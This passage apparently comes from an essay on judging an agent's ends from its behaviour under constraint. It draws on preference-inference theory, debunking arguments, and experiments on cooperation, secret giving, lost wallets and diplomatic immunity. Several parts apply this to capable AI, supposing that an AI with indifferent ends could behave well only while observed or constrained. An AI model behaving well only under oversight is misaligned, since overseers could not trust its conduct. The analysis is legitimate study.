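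An observer who knows an agent's ends may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation, because they may not know what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each one works on its present patients. Doctors then want to use it on patients whose blood pressure a second drug has altered. The paper constructs two sets of beliefs that both fit everything observed so far. With one set, the AI expects the first treatment to succeed for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%, so it chooses the second. With the other, it expects 80% and 40%, so it chooses the first.

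They also prove that an observer can sometimes rule out particular choices in advance if the agent is competent and acts optimally. This is easier when the situation in question was common in the observed data. If people have watched an agent almost entirely under constraint, a situation without constraints is about as far from the data as it could be.

### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

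The results so far assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They split conduct into a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a *planner*, the process, good or bad, that turns those wants into actions. Any reward function then fits any conduct, because some possible planner would produce that conduct from it. A shopkeeper who always gives correct change may want to be honest and succeed at it, or he may want to cheat every customer and fail every time.

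Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a preference for simple explanations would not exclude the second account, even though it sounds complicated. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner together. A programmer needs only two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner, to turn a man who competently pursues honesty into one who pursues dishonesty with perfect incompetence. Some accounts that explain nothing are among the simplest, such as the one in which the shopkeeper wants nothing and merely does what he does.

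These proofs assume that the observer already knows the environment and everything the agent would do in it, so more data would not help. They also assume a "reasonable" programming language, one that can express operations like the minus sign briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without proving it, that the account most people would find sensible is more complex than the empty ones. For instance, it would have to specify how much an irrelevant number can change what a person will pay for chocolate, and why the same number has less effect on what they will pay for wine.

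People often agree about one another's motives, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. One is presumably that someone who keeps achieving a result was trying to achieve it. This would rule out the shopkeeper who tries to cheat and fails every time, and it is a safer assumption the more capable the agent is. It does not distinguish Velleman's two shopkeepers, who both intend to give correct change and both succeed.

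### The structure of the debunking argument

Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, finds these arguments in philosophical disputes about colour, mathematics, religion and much else, and thinks they all move from what explains a belief to a negative judgment of its standing. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives them two premises: some process explains why a person holds a belief, and that process is "off track", meaning that it does not follow the truth. One of his examples is a doting mother who thinks whatever her son does is admirable, and would think so even if he did the opposite. Her admiration is equally probable whether or not he deserves it, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1. The shopkeeper's correct change has a ratio of 1.03, which makes it only slightly stronger evidence.

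The argument about capable agents can be put in the same form:

1. Observers believe that capable agents have good ends because they have seen those agents behave well.
2. The agents were under constraints at the time.
3. Under those constraints, agents with indifferent ends would have behaved almost as well.
4. So observers would probably hold the belief even if the agents' ends were indifferent.
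5. So, unless observers have other evidence, the belief is not justified.

Game theory supports the third premise, at least where dependence, reputation or checks are strong. The first premise is easier to challenge. Kahane points out that this kind of argument works only if the belief comes entirely from processes that don't track the truth. If people's belief that capable agents have good ends rests partly on knowing how some of those agents behave in private, the argument removes only part of the support for that belief.

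Epistemologists distinguish two ways new information can defeat a belief. As McGrath explains, a *rebutting* defeater counts against the belief itself, while an *undercutting* defeater counts against the connection between the belief and its grounds. Someone who believes a table is red because it looks red, then learns that it is under red light, has an undercutting defeater. Kelp's *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat* points out that the table may still be red, because a red table also looks red under red light. Sinclair's *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* discusses another example, from the philosopher Richard Joyce. A man believes that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, then discovers that someone once slipped him a pill that causes this belief. The discovery makes the belief doubtful without showing that it is false.

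The premises listed above undercut the belief in good ends in the same way. A finding that the shopkeeper had shortchanged a blind customer would be a rebutting defeater.

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) makes a much more ambitious argument of this type. Street argues that natural selection strongly influenced people's judgements about what is valuable, and asks why those judgements should match moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes. If selection had no connection with such truths, trusting it to lead us to them is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If a realist replies that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp these truths, Street offers a simpler explanation. Judging that one should look after one's children and return favours would have helped people leave descendants whether or not the judgements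 were true.

Street's conclusion is hard to escape by further thought, because people can test their value judgements only against other value judgements, which selection has also influenced. An observer of the shopkeeper is better placed, because they can look for conduct that his constraints do not explain. But Street's point about simplicity does not carry over to the shopkeeper. Her explanation does without independent moral truths, whereas he must have some final ends on either account, so assuming that those ends are indifferent is not clearly simpler.

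### Objections

Few constraints are complete, so ordinary life provides some evidence to which this argument does not apply. People tip in restaurants they will never visit again and give directions to strangers who cannot repay them. With the figures used earlier, one returned banknote is as much evidence of good ends as about 48 honest sales, even if the sales are independent. Three such acts, if also independent, would raise the probability of good ends from 0.50 to 0.99.

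This seems right about people the observer knows well. Someone who has lived with the shopkeeper for years has seen him tired, annoyed and off his guard, in situations where he had little to gain by being kind. But a witness is usually a constraint, so the most informative conduct is also the hardest to observe. Suppose the observer never sees what happens to the banknotes, and each theft has a one in ten chance of coming to light. The probability of hearing of no theft is then 0.99 if the shopkeeper's ends are good and 0.92 if they are indifferent, so the likelihood ratio drops from 4.5 to about 1.08. People who know a politician or a company only through its public record are often in this position. A suspicious observer can take this too far and refuse to let any conduct count. The philosopher John Danaher has raised this problem about AI, comparing it with sceptical theism, the view that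 apparently pointless evil is no evidence against God.

Another objection is that good ends may be the more likely explanation before anyone looks at the conduct. Parents generally love their children, most people feel some sympathy for those in pain, and nearly everyone can report caring about somebody. An observer might therefore start with a probability of 0.9 that the shopkeeper's ends are good. Seeing an honest sale would raise that only to 0.903, and the observer could go on believing it.

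The likelihood ratio is consistent with this, because it measures only what the conduct adds. The observer's confidence would be justified by whatever justified the 0.9. The good conduct of other shopkeepers under the same constraints cannot justify it, because that is the same kind of weak evidence. Simplicity cannot justify it either, if Armstrong and Mindermann are right. And what makes 0.9 reasonable for a human being, such as a childhood among people who loved him, may be missing for a company or a machine. A second observer who started at 0.1 would also barely move, to 0.103. Two people can therefore watch the same agent behave well for years and still disagree about its ends, without either of them reasoning badly.

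The argument also appears to excuse bad conduct, because if constraints can make an indifferent agent behave well, they can also make a good one behave badly. Suppose one of Adam Smith's Parisian servants, dismissed and destitute, would steal food with probability 0.90 if his ends were good and 0.97 if they were indifferent. The likelihood ratio is about 0.93, so an observer who learns of the theft should lower the probability of good ends only from 0.50 to 0.48.

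This consequence is correct, and the debunker should accept it. Kahane notes that debunking arguments can apply to both sides of a dispute. Most people already make this allowance for a bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint. Conduct that goes against the pressure is much more informative. If the servant went hungry rather than steal, the ratio would be 0.10/0.03, and the probability of good ends would rise to about 0.77. A cynic who explains away the shopkeeper's honesty but holds the theft against the servant also misjudges constraints, in the opposite direction from someone under the illusion of good ends.

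## Why intelligent people seem good, and how they behave in experiments

Someone who knows that a shopkeeper would lose his regular customers by cheating could take this into account and infer little about his honesty from his giving correct change. Psychologists have found that people often give a constraint too little weight, even when an experimenter has just told them about it.

### Reading character from conduct

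Edward Jones and Victor Harris published the best-known experiment in 1967. American students read a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba and estimated its writer's true opinion of Castro, on a scale from 10 (most hostile) to 70 (most favourable). When the students believed that the writers had chosen which side to argue, they put the pro-Castro writers at about 60 and the anti-Castro writers at about 17. When they believed that someone else had assigned the side, they had almost no reason to infer the writers' opinions from the essays, but they still put them at about 44 and 23, which only halved the gap.

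Psychologists call this *correspondence bias*, the habit of inferring character from behavior that the situation explains. Some of the remaining gap may come from sound reasoning, since a person who writes well for a side might have some sympathy with it. But half the original gap seems too large to explain that way.

Other researchers have repeated the result with different topics and in different countries. In 1998 Incheol Choi and Richard Nisbett found it in both Korean and American students. The bias shrank among the Koreans, but not the Americans, after they had experienced the same constraint as the writer. In a 1988 experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, participants watched silent films of a nervous-looking woman and learned that she was discussing embarrassing topics. Those who also had to memorise the topics were more likely to conclude that she was an anxious person, even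 though the topics they were memorising explained her nerves. Gilbert proposed that people judge character first, with little effort, and then have to work to correct for the situation.

The constraints on capable people are usually harder to notice than an assigned essay topic. A client sees that her lawyer is honest and may never think about the professional body that could end his career. Correspondence bias could therefore easily lead people to mistake constrained behavior for evidence of good ends. But the bias applies to everyone's conduct, so it does not explain why people would associate goodness with intelligence in particular. Perhaps capable people tend to hold positions where others watch them closely, so observers see them at their best. People may also infer one trait from the other without seeing any conduct.

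### Inferring good motives from intelligence

Myers and Everett tested this second possibility in their five main studies. British participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, and rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected the agent to be. As in the earlier pilots, participants expected a more intelligent agent to be more moral, whether it was Tom or the AI.

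This could be reasonable if "moral" means knowing what people consider right and wrong, since an intelligent agent should be better at learning that. Three of the studies therefore measured *moral competence* (understanding moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and justifying actions) separately from *moral motivation* (concern to avoid harm, help others and be fair). In these studies, Myers and Everett also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had. This is close to Bostrom's definition and implies nothing about what the goal is.

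In one of these studies, 362 participants rated an agent of very low intelligence, then rated it again after reading that a breakthrough (a pill, in the case of Tom, the human) had made it superhumanly intelligent. Ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.4 points on a seven-point scale for both agents. Ratings of moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI, the AI, or 0.56 and 1.07 standard deviations (*d*). Participants inferred that the agent's motives had improved, although they had learned only that it was now better at getting what it wanted.

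The larger effect for AI may not be reliable. It did not appear when separate groups rated agents of high and low intelligence, or when participants directly rated how much a gain in intelligence would change an agent's moral motivation (*d* = 0.92 for the AI and 0.89 for the human). One possible reason for the difference is that a very unintelligent AI hardly seems to have motives, so some of the increase could come from participants starting to see it as an agent at all.

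The results on danger were mixed:

| What participants rated | More intelligent AI | More intelligent human |
|---|---|---|
| An agent of high or low general intelligence | No clear difference | Less dangerous |
| An agent before and after a gain in general intelligence | Not less dangerous | More dangerous |
| An agent of high or low skill at reaching goals | No clear difference | No clear difference |
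| An agent before and after a gain in that skill | Slightly less dangerous | More dangerous |
| How much a gain in that skill would change the danger | More dangerous | More dangerous |

Myers and Everett suggest that participants see a more intelligent agent as more able to do harm but less willing to, and that these two judgments have opposing effects. If so, people can fear a superintelligent machine even if they believe it would mean well. Trust changed more consistently for AI. When OmegaAI became better at reaching its goals, participants trusted it much more (*d* = 1.05), while the same change in Tom made no significant difference (*d* = 0.12).

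A simple explanation could be the halo effect, in which one good quality raises people's opinion of all the others. Myers and Everett doubt that this fully explains the results, because the ratings did not all move together. In one study, for instance, a gain in morality raised ratings of intelligence more than a gain in intelligence raised ratings of morality. They also cite earlier work by Koverola and colleagues, who found that people associated superhuman intelligence with immorality when it came from enhancing a human brain. The inference from intelligence to goodness therefore has exceptions, at least when people find the source of the intelligence unnatural.

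All of these studies described an agent's intelligence in words and showed none of its conduct, so participants cannot have been misreading constrained behaviour during the study and must have already held the belief. They might have acquired it from years of watching capable people behave well under constraint, which is the debunking explanation, or they might have correctly noticed that intelligent people tend to be kinder.

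### Intelligence and repeated cooperation

*Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2015) provides the most detailed evidence on how intelligent people cooperate. In its experiments, at the University of Warwick, participants first took a reasoning test, with 30 seconds to find the missing piece of each of 30 patterns. Two days later they returned in two groups, those who had scored above the median and the rest. The groups were similar in personality and attitude to risk, and in the main experiment the researchers did not tell participants how they had been grouped.

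The members of each group then played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with one another for money. Two players who cooperated got 48 points each, and two who defected got 25 each. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player got 12. After every round, the pair had a 0.75 chance of playing another, and when a game ended, everyone switched to a new partner.

The two groups cooperated at similar rates at first, then diverged after about 20 rounds. Cooperation rose among the high scorers until nearly everyone cooperated, and slowly declined among the low scorers. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016), a later version with more sessions, reports eventual rates of 80 to 90% for the high scorers and about 40% for the low scorers. In the 2015 version, roughly a third of each group defected in every round at first. By the last five games,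 about half of the low scorers and almost none of the high scorers did so.

If the high scorers had cared more about their partners, they would probably have cooperated more from the start. When Proto and colleagues formed groups by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, the more agreeable group cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but most of the difference later disappeared. Groups formed by intelligence did not differ at first but differed greatly after they gained experience.

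High scorers were better at sticking to a profitable plan. A player who defects on a cooperating partner gains 2 points immediately, but loses 23 in each later round if the partner stops cooperating. With a continuation probability of 0.75, the player can expect three more rounds on average, and so risks 69 points to gain 2. Low scorers defected in this situation more often, even just after both players had cooperated. Each such defection made the partner less likely to cooperate, and the small differences accumulated. In a game where defecting brought no immediate gain, both groups cooperated at similar rates. High scorers were at least as ready as low scorers to punish a partner who had defected.

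Proto and colleagues then lowered the continuation probability to 0.5. Cooperation did not become common in either group, and the high scorers lost most of their advantage. In the 2015 version, which had only 60 participants at this setting, the low scorers cooperated a little more than the high scorers, in 16% of choices against 12%. In a pair of sessions where participants knew their scores, the low scorers cooperated in 30% of choices and the high scorers in 17%. One low-scoring session had to stop early because a participant shouted "Lets Cooperate!" across the room. In the later version, which had more sessions, both groups cooperated at similar, low rates, except in one high-scoring session where cooperation rose.

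The intelligent players' behavior at a continuation probability of 0.5 can't be explained by cooperation no longer being rational. By the condition that governed the stamp collector's honesty, these payoffs can sustain cooperation at any continuation probability of at least (50 − 48)/(50 − 25), or 0.08, and both settings are far above that. The settings differ in how much a player risks by trusting a partner who may not cooperate.

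Suppose a player must choose between always defecting and cooperating until his partner defects, and suppose that a share *x* of his possible partners are conditional cooperators of this kind, while the rest always defect. His expected totals are:

| Continuation probability | Cooperate until betrayed | Always defect | Cooperation pays when *x* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 192*x* + 87(1 − *x*) | 125*x* + 100(1 − *x*) | 0.16 |
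| 0.5 | 96*x* + 37(1 − *x*) | 75*x* + 50(1 − *x*) | 0.38 |

Mutual cooperation was still an equilibrium at 0.5, but it was worth trying only if more than twice as many partners were willing to cooperate, and it paid less when it worked. The high scorers' cooperation therefore depended on the payoffs, as instrumental cooperation would. This does not prove that they were indifferent to their partners, because someone who cares moderately about a stranger may also stop cooperating when it becomes riskier. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that intelligent people are generally inclined to cooperate.

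Proto and colleagues also asked some participants afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. High and low scorers gave similar answers. Self-reports are weak evidence about motives, but these don't suggest that the more intelligent participants had better ones.

Several other experiments support this interpretation:

- *Intelligence and strategy choice in indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2025) closely replicated a 2022 study by the same team. Intelligence was again unrelated to cooperation in the first round, but more intelligent players were more likely to cooperate conditionally and made fewer mistakes in carrying out their strategies.
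- Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had people play against robots that they knew would cooperate until betrayed and then defect forever. People cooperated more when the game was likelier to continue, although a robot gains nothing from anyone's kindness.
- Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that telling players about one another's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent trusted less intelligent partners less.

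The last result suggests that intelligent players cooperate partly because they expect a partner to respond sensibly. When Proto and colleagues mixed high and low scorers in the same sessions, cooperation rose in both groups, and their earnings eventually converged. The low scorers did better in the mixed sessions than among themselves, so it would be unfair to say that intelligent players simply exploit everyone else. People who have to deal with each other again may benefit from an intelligent partner, whatever his final ends are.

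### Intelligence in single encounters

Games that people play only once are more informative about ends, because the prospect of future rounds cannot explain cooperation. Unfortunately, the results conflict.

*Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Kanazawa and Fontaine, 2013) found that more intelligent people were more likely to defect when the game was played only once. Kanazawa and Fontaine argue that human brains evolved among people who met repeatedly and face to face, so an anonymous, one-time exchange is hard to grasp. In their view, more intelligent people defect because they understand better that such an exchange has no later consequences for them. This evolutionary theory is speculative. But if it is right, the less intelligent players who cooperated did not necessarily have better ends, because they were responding to constraints that they wrongly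 felt were still there.

Burks and colleagues (2009) studied a single exchange in which one player decides how much to send and the other then decides how much to return. According to Proto and colleagues, people with higher scores sent more as first movers. As second movers, they returned more to generous partners and less to ungenerous ones. The larger first transfer is ambiguous, because someone who expects to get the money back might send it out of self-interest. The second mover has nothing more to gain from generosity, so repaying trust is better evidence of a good end, or at least of wanting to be fair to people who are fair.

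*Smart or Selfish* (Lohse, 2014) used a *public goods game*, in which each member of a group can keep money or put it into a common fund that benefits everyone. In groups of four students, each €0.20 a student contributed paid €0.10 to every member, including the contributor. The contributor therefore lost €0.10, and the other three gained €0.30 between them. Lohse measured reflection with three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. Students who got all three right contributed 73% of their money on average, compared with 44% for those who got all three wrong.

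Some people contribute to such a fund because they misunderstand the rules. To allow for this, Lohse had other students play with a computer program, which received no money and would contribute the same amount whatever the students did. The lowest scorers still contributed 36% and the rest about 25%. If confusion explains these contributions, concern for other people added about 8 percentage points to the lowest scorers' contributions and almost 50 to the highest scorers'. This is some of the best experimental evidence that more reflective people have better ends. But it comes from one university, and the link between scores and contributions disappeared when Lohse gave students only seven seconds to decide.

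Lohse also cites studies on both sides. Chen and colleagues (2013) found that people with higher university entrance scores were more generous in *dictator games*, where one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Nielsen and colleagues (2014) found that people who never contributed to a public good scored higher on the reflection test than those who cooperated.

| Study | Type of game | What people with higher scores did |
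|---|---|---|
| Kanazawa and Fontaine | Single prisoner's dilemma | Defected more |
| Burks and colleagues | Single exchange in turns | Sent more first, then matched their partner's generosity |
| Lohse | Single public goods game | Contributed more, unless they had to hurry |
| Chen and colleagues | Dictator game | Gave more |
| Nielsen and colleagues | Public goods game | Were more often strict free-riders |

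The Swedish economists Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson reviewed a wider set of laboratory games and found equally mixed results. More intelligent people gave less in four studies and more in three, while two studies found no association. The studies differ in how they measured intelligence and in how much a participant could gain by being selfish, so counting them does not settle the question. But a strong general effect of intelligence on people's ends would probably produce a clearer pattern.

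### Giving, voting and cars in Sweden

In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2023), the same two economists looked outside the laboratory. They linked the intelligence tests that Swedish men took for military service, usually at 18 or 19, to official records of what the men did decades later. The data cover about 1.2 million men, nearly all those born in Sweden between 1951 and 1979. Men who scored one standard deviation higher were 41% more likely to have given to a major charity, 30% more likely to have voted in the 2009 European election and 14% more likely to live in a household with an environmentally friendly car.

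Intelligent men may simply have had more generous parents or better schools, so Elinder and Erixson compared 5,890 pairs of male twins. A twin who scored one standard deviation higher than his brother was 26% more likely to give, 11% more likely to vote and 13% more likely to have such a car. Family background thus seems to explain much, but not all, of the original association with giving and voting. Differences in income explained little of the remaining association. The result for cars was fragile, and Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*, reports that it was not statistically significant among twins in the version published in *The Economic Journal*.

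Other people could observe all three acts to some extent:

- **Charity.** A gift entered the data only if the donor gave the charity his identity number, which the charity passed to the tax agency. Friends and neighbours need not have known. Anonymous gifts, which would reveal most about a donor's ends, are missing.
- **Voting.** Officials record who has voted, and anyone at the polling station can see who turns up. Turnout was only 45.5%, however, so a man who stayed at home was hardly conspicuous.
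- **Cars.** Neighbours and colleagues can see what a household drives, so the choice of a car can easily affect its owner's reputation.

Donors face much weaker constraints than a shopkeeper does, because people are not ruined for failing to give to charity. Donors could get a tax reduction of 25%, but they still paid most of the gift themselves, and gifts did not cluster at the minimum that qualified for the reduction. Reputation may have played some part. Elinder and Erixson mention a theory that intelligent people give partly to show that they can afford to, since they can replace the money more easily. This seems unlikely to explain every gift that only a charity and a tax official knew about.

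In a separate survey of 581 men from the same enlistment data, those who scored a standard deviation higher rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations more altruistic. People have a reason to flatter themselves on such a question, so the records of giving are better evidence. Elinder and Erixson also cite studies in which more intelligent people commit fewer crimes. That is weak evidence of good ends, because people who are better at foreseeing punishment have more reason to avoid crime.

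The Swedish data make it plausible that intelligent people have slightly better ends on average, at least in a rich country with a strong tradition of public spirit. The association is too weak to predict much about any one person. Only about 24% of men one standard deviation above average in intelligence had a recorded gift in four years, compared with about 17% of average men, although some of the others may have given anonymously. The participants who credited a suddenly brilliant Tom with half a standard deviation more moral motivation were probably right about the direction. But they had been told nothing about his upbringing, and among real twins, a good part of the difference in giving disappeared once upbringing was the same.

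## What people do when unobserved or powerful

Glaucon imagined what two men would do with a ring of invisibility. Experimenters have since come fairly close to testing this by hiding people's choices from everyone else or by giving them control over other people's money. Diplomats in New York had a limited form of the same impunity for years, because the city could not make them pay parking fines.

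### Giving that nobody can trace

In an ordinary dictator game, the dictator and the recipient do not know each other, but the experimenter knows who gave what. In one early version, about 70% of dictators gave something, and recipients got 24% of the money on average. Some of those dictators may have given only so that the experimenter would think well of them.

In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, a 1991 working paper published in 1994, Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues removed this motive. Fourteen people at a time each took an unmarked envelope to the back of the room and opened it inside a large cardboard box. Twelve of the envelopes each held ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, and the other two held only blank slips. Each person pocketed ten items and sealed the other ten in the envelope for a stranger in another room. Every returned envelope felt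 equally thick, and a stranger who found only paper could not tell whether the sender had kept all the money or had never had any.

Of the 36 dictators who had money, about two thirds gave nothing, and 84% gave $1 or less. Two gave $5, and one gave $9. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that people share in these games mainly because they care what others think.

*Giving in Dictator Games* (Koch and Normann, 2005), which begins with Glaucon's argument, tested whether the remaining givers wanted the recipient to know that someone had been fair. Koch and Normann repeated the procedure in England and posted the money to people picked at random from British phone books. Some recipients got an explanation of the experiment with their coins, while others got only the coins. The share of dictators who gave nothing was 58% with the explanation, 64% without it, and 64% in the original experiment. Dictators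 who did give gave about a quarter of their money, even when the recipient could not know that there had been a choice.

The low level of secret giving has therefore replicated. The effect of hiding choices from the experimenter is less certain, because a 1998 study by Bolton and colleagues, cited by Koch and Normann, found no significant effect. If the figures of 70% and 36% are roughly right, and everyone who gives in secret would also give openly, only about half of the people who give when the experimenter can see them would also give in secret.

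If real observers make people more generous, pictures of eyes might do so as well. Haley and Fessler reported in 2005 that dictators gave more when a computer screen showed a stylised pair of eyes. The meta-analyses since then conflict:

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nettle and colleagues, 2013 | Dictator games | More people gave something, but the average gift did not rise |
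| Northover and colleagues, 2017 | 26 experiments on the amount given and 27 on whether people gave | No effect on either |
| Dear and colleagues, 2019 | 15 experiments on antisocial behaviour such as littering and theft | 35% lower risk of bad behaviour |

Pictures of eyes might deter bad behaviour without encouraging generosity, or the positive results might reflect small studies and selective publication. Either way, a picture doesn't let anyone see what a person did. Bradley and colleagues (2018) reviewed 134 studies of observability more broadly and found that people behave somewhat better when others can see them. The correlation was only 0.14, so observation seems to matter, but much less than Glaucon supposed.

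### Casino chips and misdelivered cash

People who play the dictator in a laboratory game know that someone is studying them, even if nobody can trace their choices. In *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, the psychologist Robert Kurzban points out that their situation is odd, because a dictator who gives nothing has come to a laboratory, read the instructions and then done nothing. Outside the laboratory, people could share their cash with strangers at any time, but they rarely do.

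Winking and Mizer therefore ran the game in 2013 at bus stops in Las Vegas, on people who did not know it was an experiment. *Winking and Mizer (2013) on a Field Experiment with the Dictator Game* (2016) describes the procedure. One actor stood near the bus stop and turned away to take a phone call. A second hurried past, pretended to find $20 in casino chips in his pocket, explained that he was late for the airport and offered them to the person waiting. In one of two versions, he added that the person could split the chips with the man on the phone. None of the 60 people in the two versions shared any chips. When Winking and Mizer openly recruited people at the same bus stops for an experiment, most of them shared.

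This striking result does not show that all laboratory generosity is an act. In a comment at Decision Science News, Guido Biele objected that the man on the phone was only a bystander, whereas a laboratory recipient has also come for the experiment, and the instructions introduce him as someone who might get a share. A person who keeps a gift also takes nothing that belongs to anyone else, while the shepherd in Plato's story committed murder and seized a throne.

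In *From the Lab to the Field*, Stoop (2012) tested whether people would return money that was clearly someone else's. Forty households in the Dutch city of Tilburg each found a transparent envelope in their mailbox, apparently delivered by mistake. It held two €5 notes and a card thanking a volunteer at the local university. To return it, they had to post it again or take it to the right address, and nobody would have known if they had kept it. Twenty households returned it with money inside. Eleven of them delivered it in person, perhaps hoping for thanks, but the other nine posted it.

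Stoop also gave such envelopes to three groups of 40 people who knew they were in a study, and between 16 and 23 people in each group sent the money on. Knowing about the study made no clear difference, although a moderate effect could easily go undetected in groups this small. Stoop calculated that confirming a difference of about five percent would take 1,296 people in each group.

People seem more reluctant to keep what belongs to someone else than eager to give away what is their own. But this reluctance depends on how the situation is presented. In 2007 the economist John List let dictators take money from the recipient as well as give it. The share who gave anything fell from 71% to 35% when they could take $1, and to 10% when they could take $5.

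### Choosing not to know

Someone who acts in secret still knows what he has done. If he wants to think of himself as fair, that knowledge may be enough to make him behave fairly, even with the ring. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested how far this motive depends on knowing the consequences of one's actions.

Dictators chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for the other person, or $5 for each. When they could see all the amounts, 74% chose the equal split. In another version, they initially saw only their own amounts. The other person's amounts were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, taking the $6 was also better for the other person. Dictators could click a button to find out for free.

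About 44% of dictators did not click to look, though anyone who wanted the other person to do well would have had good reason to. When the amounts were in fact unchanged from the original ones, only 38% of dictators chose the equal split. Dana and colleagues concluded that many fair choices come from a dislike of appearing unfair, to oneself or to others.

The result has held up well. Larson and Capra's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2009) confirmed it with a double-blind procedure. *Ignorance by choice*, by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants and found that 40% chose not to learn the consequences. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that people were 15.6 percentage points more likely to be generous when experimenters told them the consequences than when they could remain ignorant. But those who chose to find out were 7 points more likely to be generous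 than those whom experimenters told, so some people find out because they intend to act on what they learn.

A wish to think well of oneself falls between a constraint and a good end. It is part of the person, so it would still restrain someone whom no one could observe. But it aims at a flattering belief rather than another person's welfare, and a person can sometimes keep that belief by not asking questions. Someone with this motive is likely to behave well where the harm is obvious and worse where it is easy to ignore.

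### Lost wallets

The largest study of honesty towards strangers had more favourable results. Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019), in *Civic honesty around the globe*, handed in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. A research assistant took each wallet to the counter of a bank, hotel, museum, post office or public office, told an employee that he had found it in the street, and left in a hurry. The wallets were transparent cases holding a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45.

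If employees had been out for themselves, they would have reported fewer of the wallets that were worth keeping. Instead they emailed the owner about 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. The rate rose in 38 of the 40 countries, and in no country was there a statistically significant fall. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where some wallets held $94.15, the rates were:

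| Contents | Share reported |
|---|---|
| No money | 46% |
| $13.45 | 61% |
| $94.15 | 72% |

Cohn and colleagues looked for constraints that might explain this. Security cameras, bystanders and the strictness of American states' lost-property laws made little difference to the pattern. The wallets that the researchers collected still held 98% of the money, so employees were not returning the wallet and keeping the cash. Survey respondents did not expect a bigger reward for returning more money.

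Cohn and colleagues left the key out of some wallets to separate concern for the owner from self-image. A key is valuable only to its owner, and employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key. That is good evidence that some of them cared about the owner. The effect of money probably has more to do with self-image. Survey respondents thought keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing when it held more money, but whether it held a key made no reliable difference.

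Observers did not expect these results. A sample of 299 people predicted that 73% of Americans would report an empty wallet, 65% would report one with $13.45, and 55% would report one with $94.15. Economists made a smaller error in the same direction. So people who mistake a shopkeeper's cooperation for good ends can still be too cynical when they think about temptation in the abstract.

The employees were more exposed than the shepherd, because they were at work and the visitor who had just handed them the wallet might have come back to ask about it. Ethics Unwrapped suggests that they may also have followed the visitor's example, since he had apparently chosen not to keep it. Neither of these reasons to be honest applies to someone who finds a wallet in an empty street.

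FORRT's *Civic honesty around the globe*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the study, with a mixed outcome. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) left wallets in Chinese cities and later went back for them. Employees again sent more emails about wallets with money, but fewer of those wallets came back with everything still inside.

*Additional Details for "A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures"*, a reply by three of the original authors, argues that this comparison is biased because money can only be taken from wallets that contained it. The reply simulated the Chinese study assuming that money had no effect on honesty. The biased measure still gave wallets with money the lower return rate in 96% of simulations, and the difference was statistically significant in 41%. This makes the contrary finding weak, although some employees clearly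 did take money.

Email turned out to be a poor measure of honesty in China, which had the lowest reporting rate in the original study, at 7% for wallets without money. Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China*, put a code on each wallet that let the finder reach the owner through WeChat, a messaging app that most people there use every day. Finders reported 59.3% of the wallets. Hung and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates directly, and none of their field wallets held money, so they did not retest the main result. But someone who ranked countries by the original figures could easily have mistaken unfamiliarity with email for dishonesty.

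People can also be generous with much more money than a wallet usually holds. Healthcare Economist describes a study by Dwyer and colleagues (2023), in which 200 people in seven countries received $10,000 each with almost no conditions. They spent more than $6,400 on average in ways that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 in gifts to charity. The experimenters asked half of them to announce their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private, and the two groups were about equally generous. However, even the private group's spending was not entirely hidden, because participants had to report it to the experimenters, and friends or relatives who benefited would have known about it.

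### Diplomats' parking in New York

Fisman and Miguel (2007) found a natural experiment in which officials escaped a penalty for years and then became subject to it. Until November 2002, New York could give parking tickets to United Nations diplomats but could not make them pay, because they had diplomatic immunity. In the five years before that, the diplomats ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, with fines of over $18 million.

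Kuwait's diplomats averaged nearly 250 unpaid parking violations each per year and Egypt's about 140, while diplomats from Sweden, Norway, Canada, Britain, Japan and several other countries had none. They all worked in the same city, with the same shortage of parking spaces and the same immunity. Violations were more common among diplomats from countries rated as more corrupt in surveys, and among those from countries where the public had a lower opinion of the United States.

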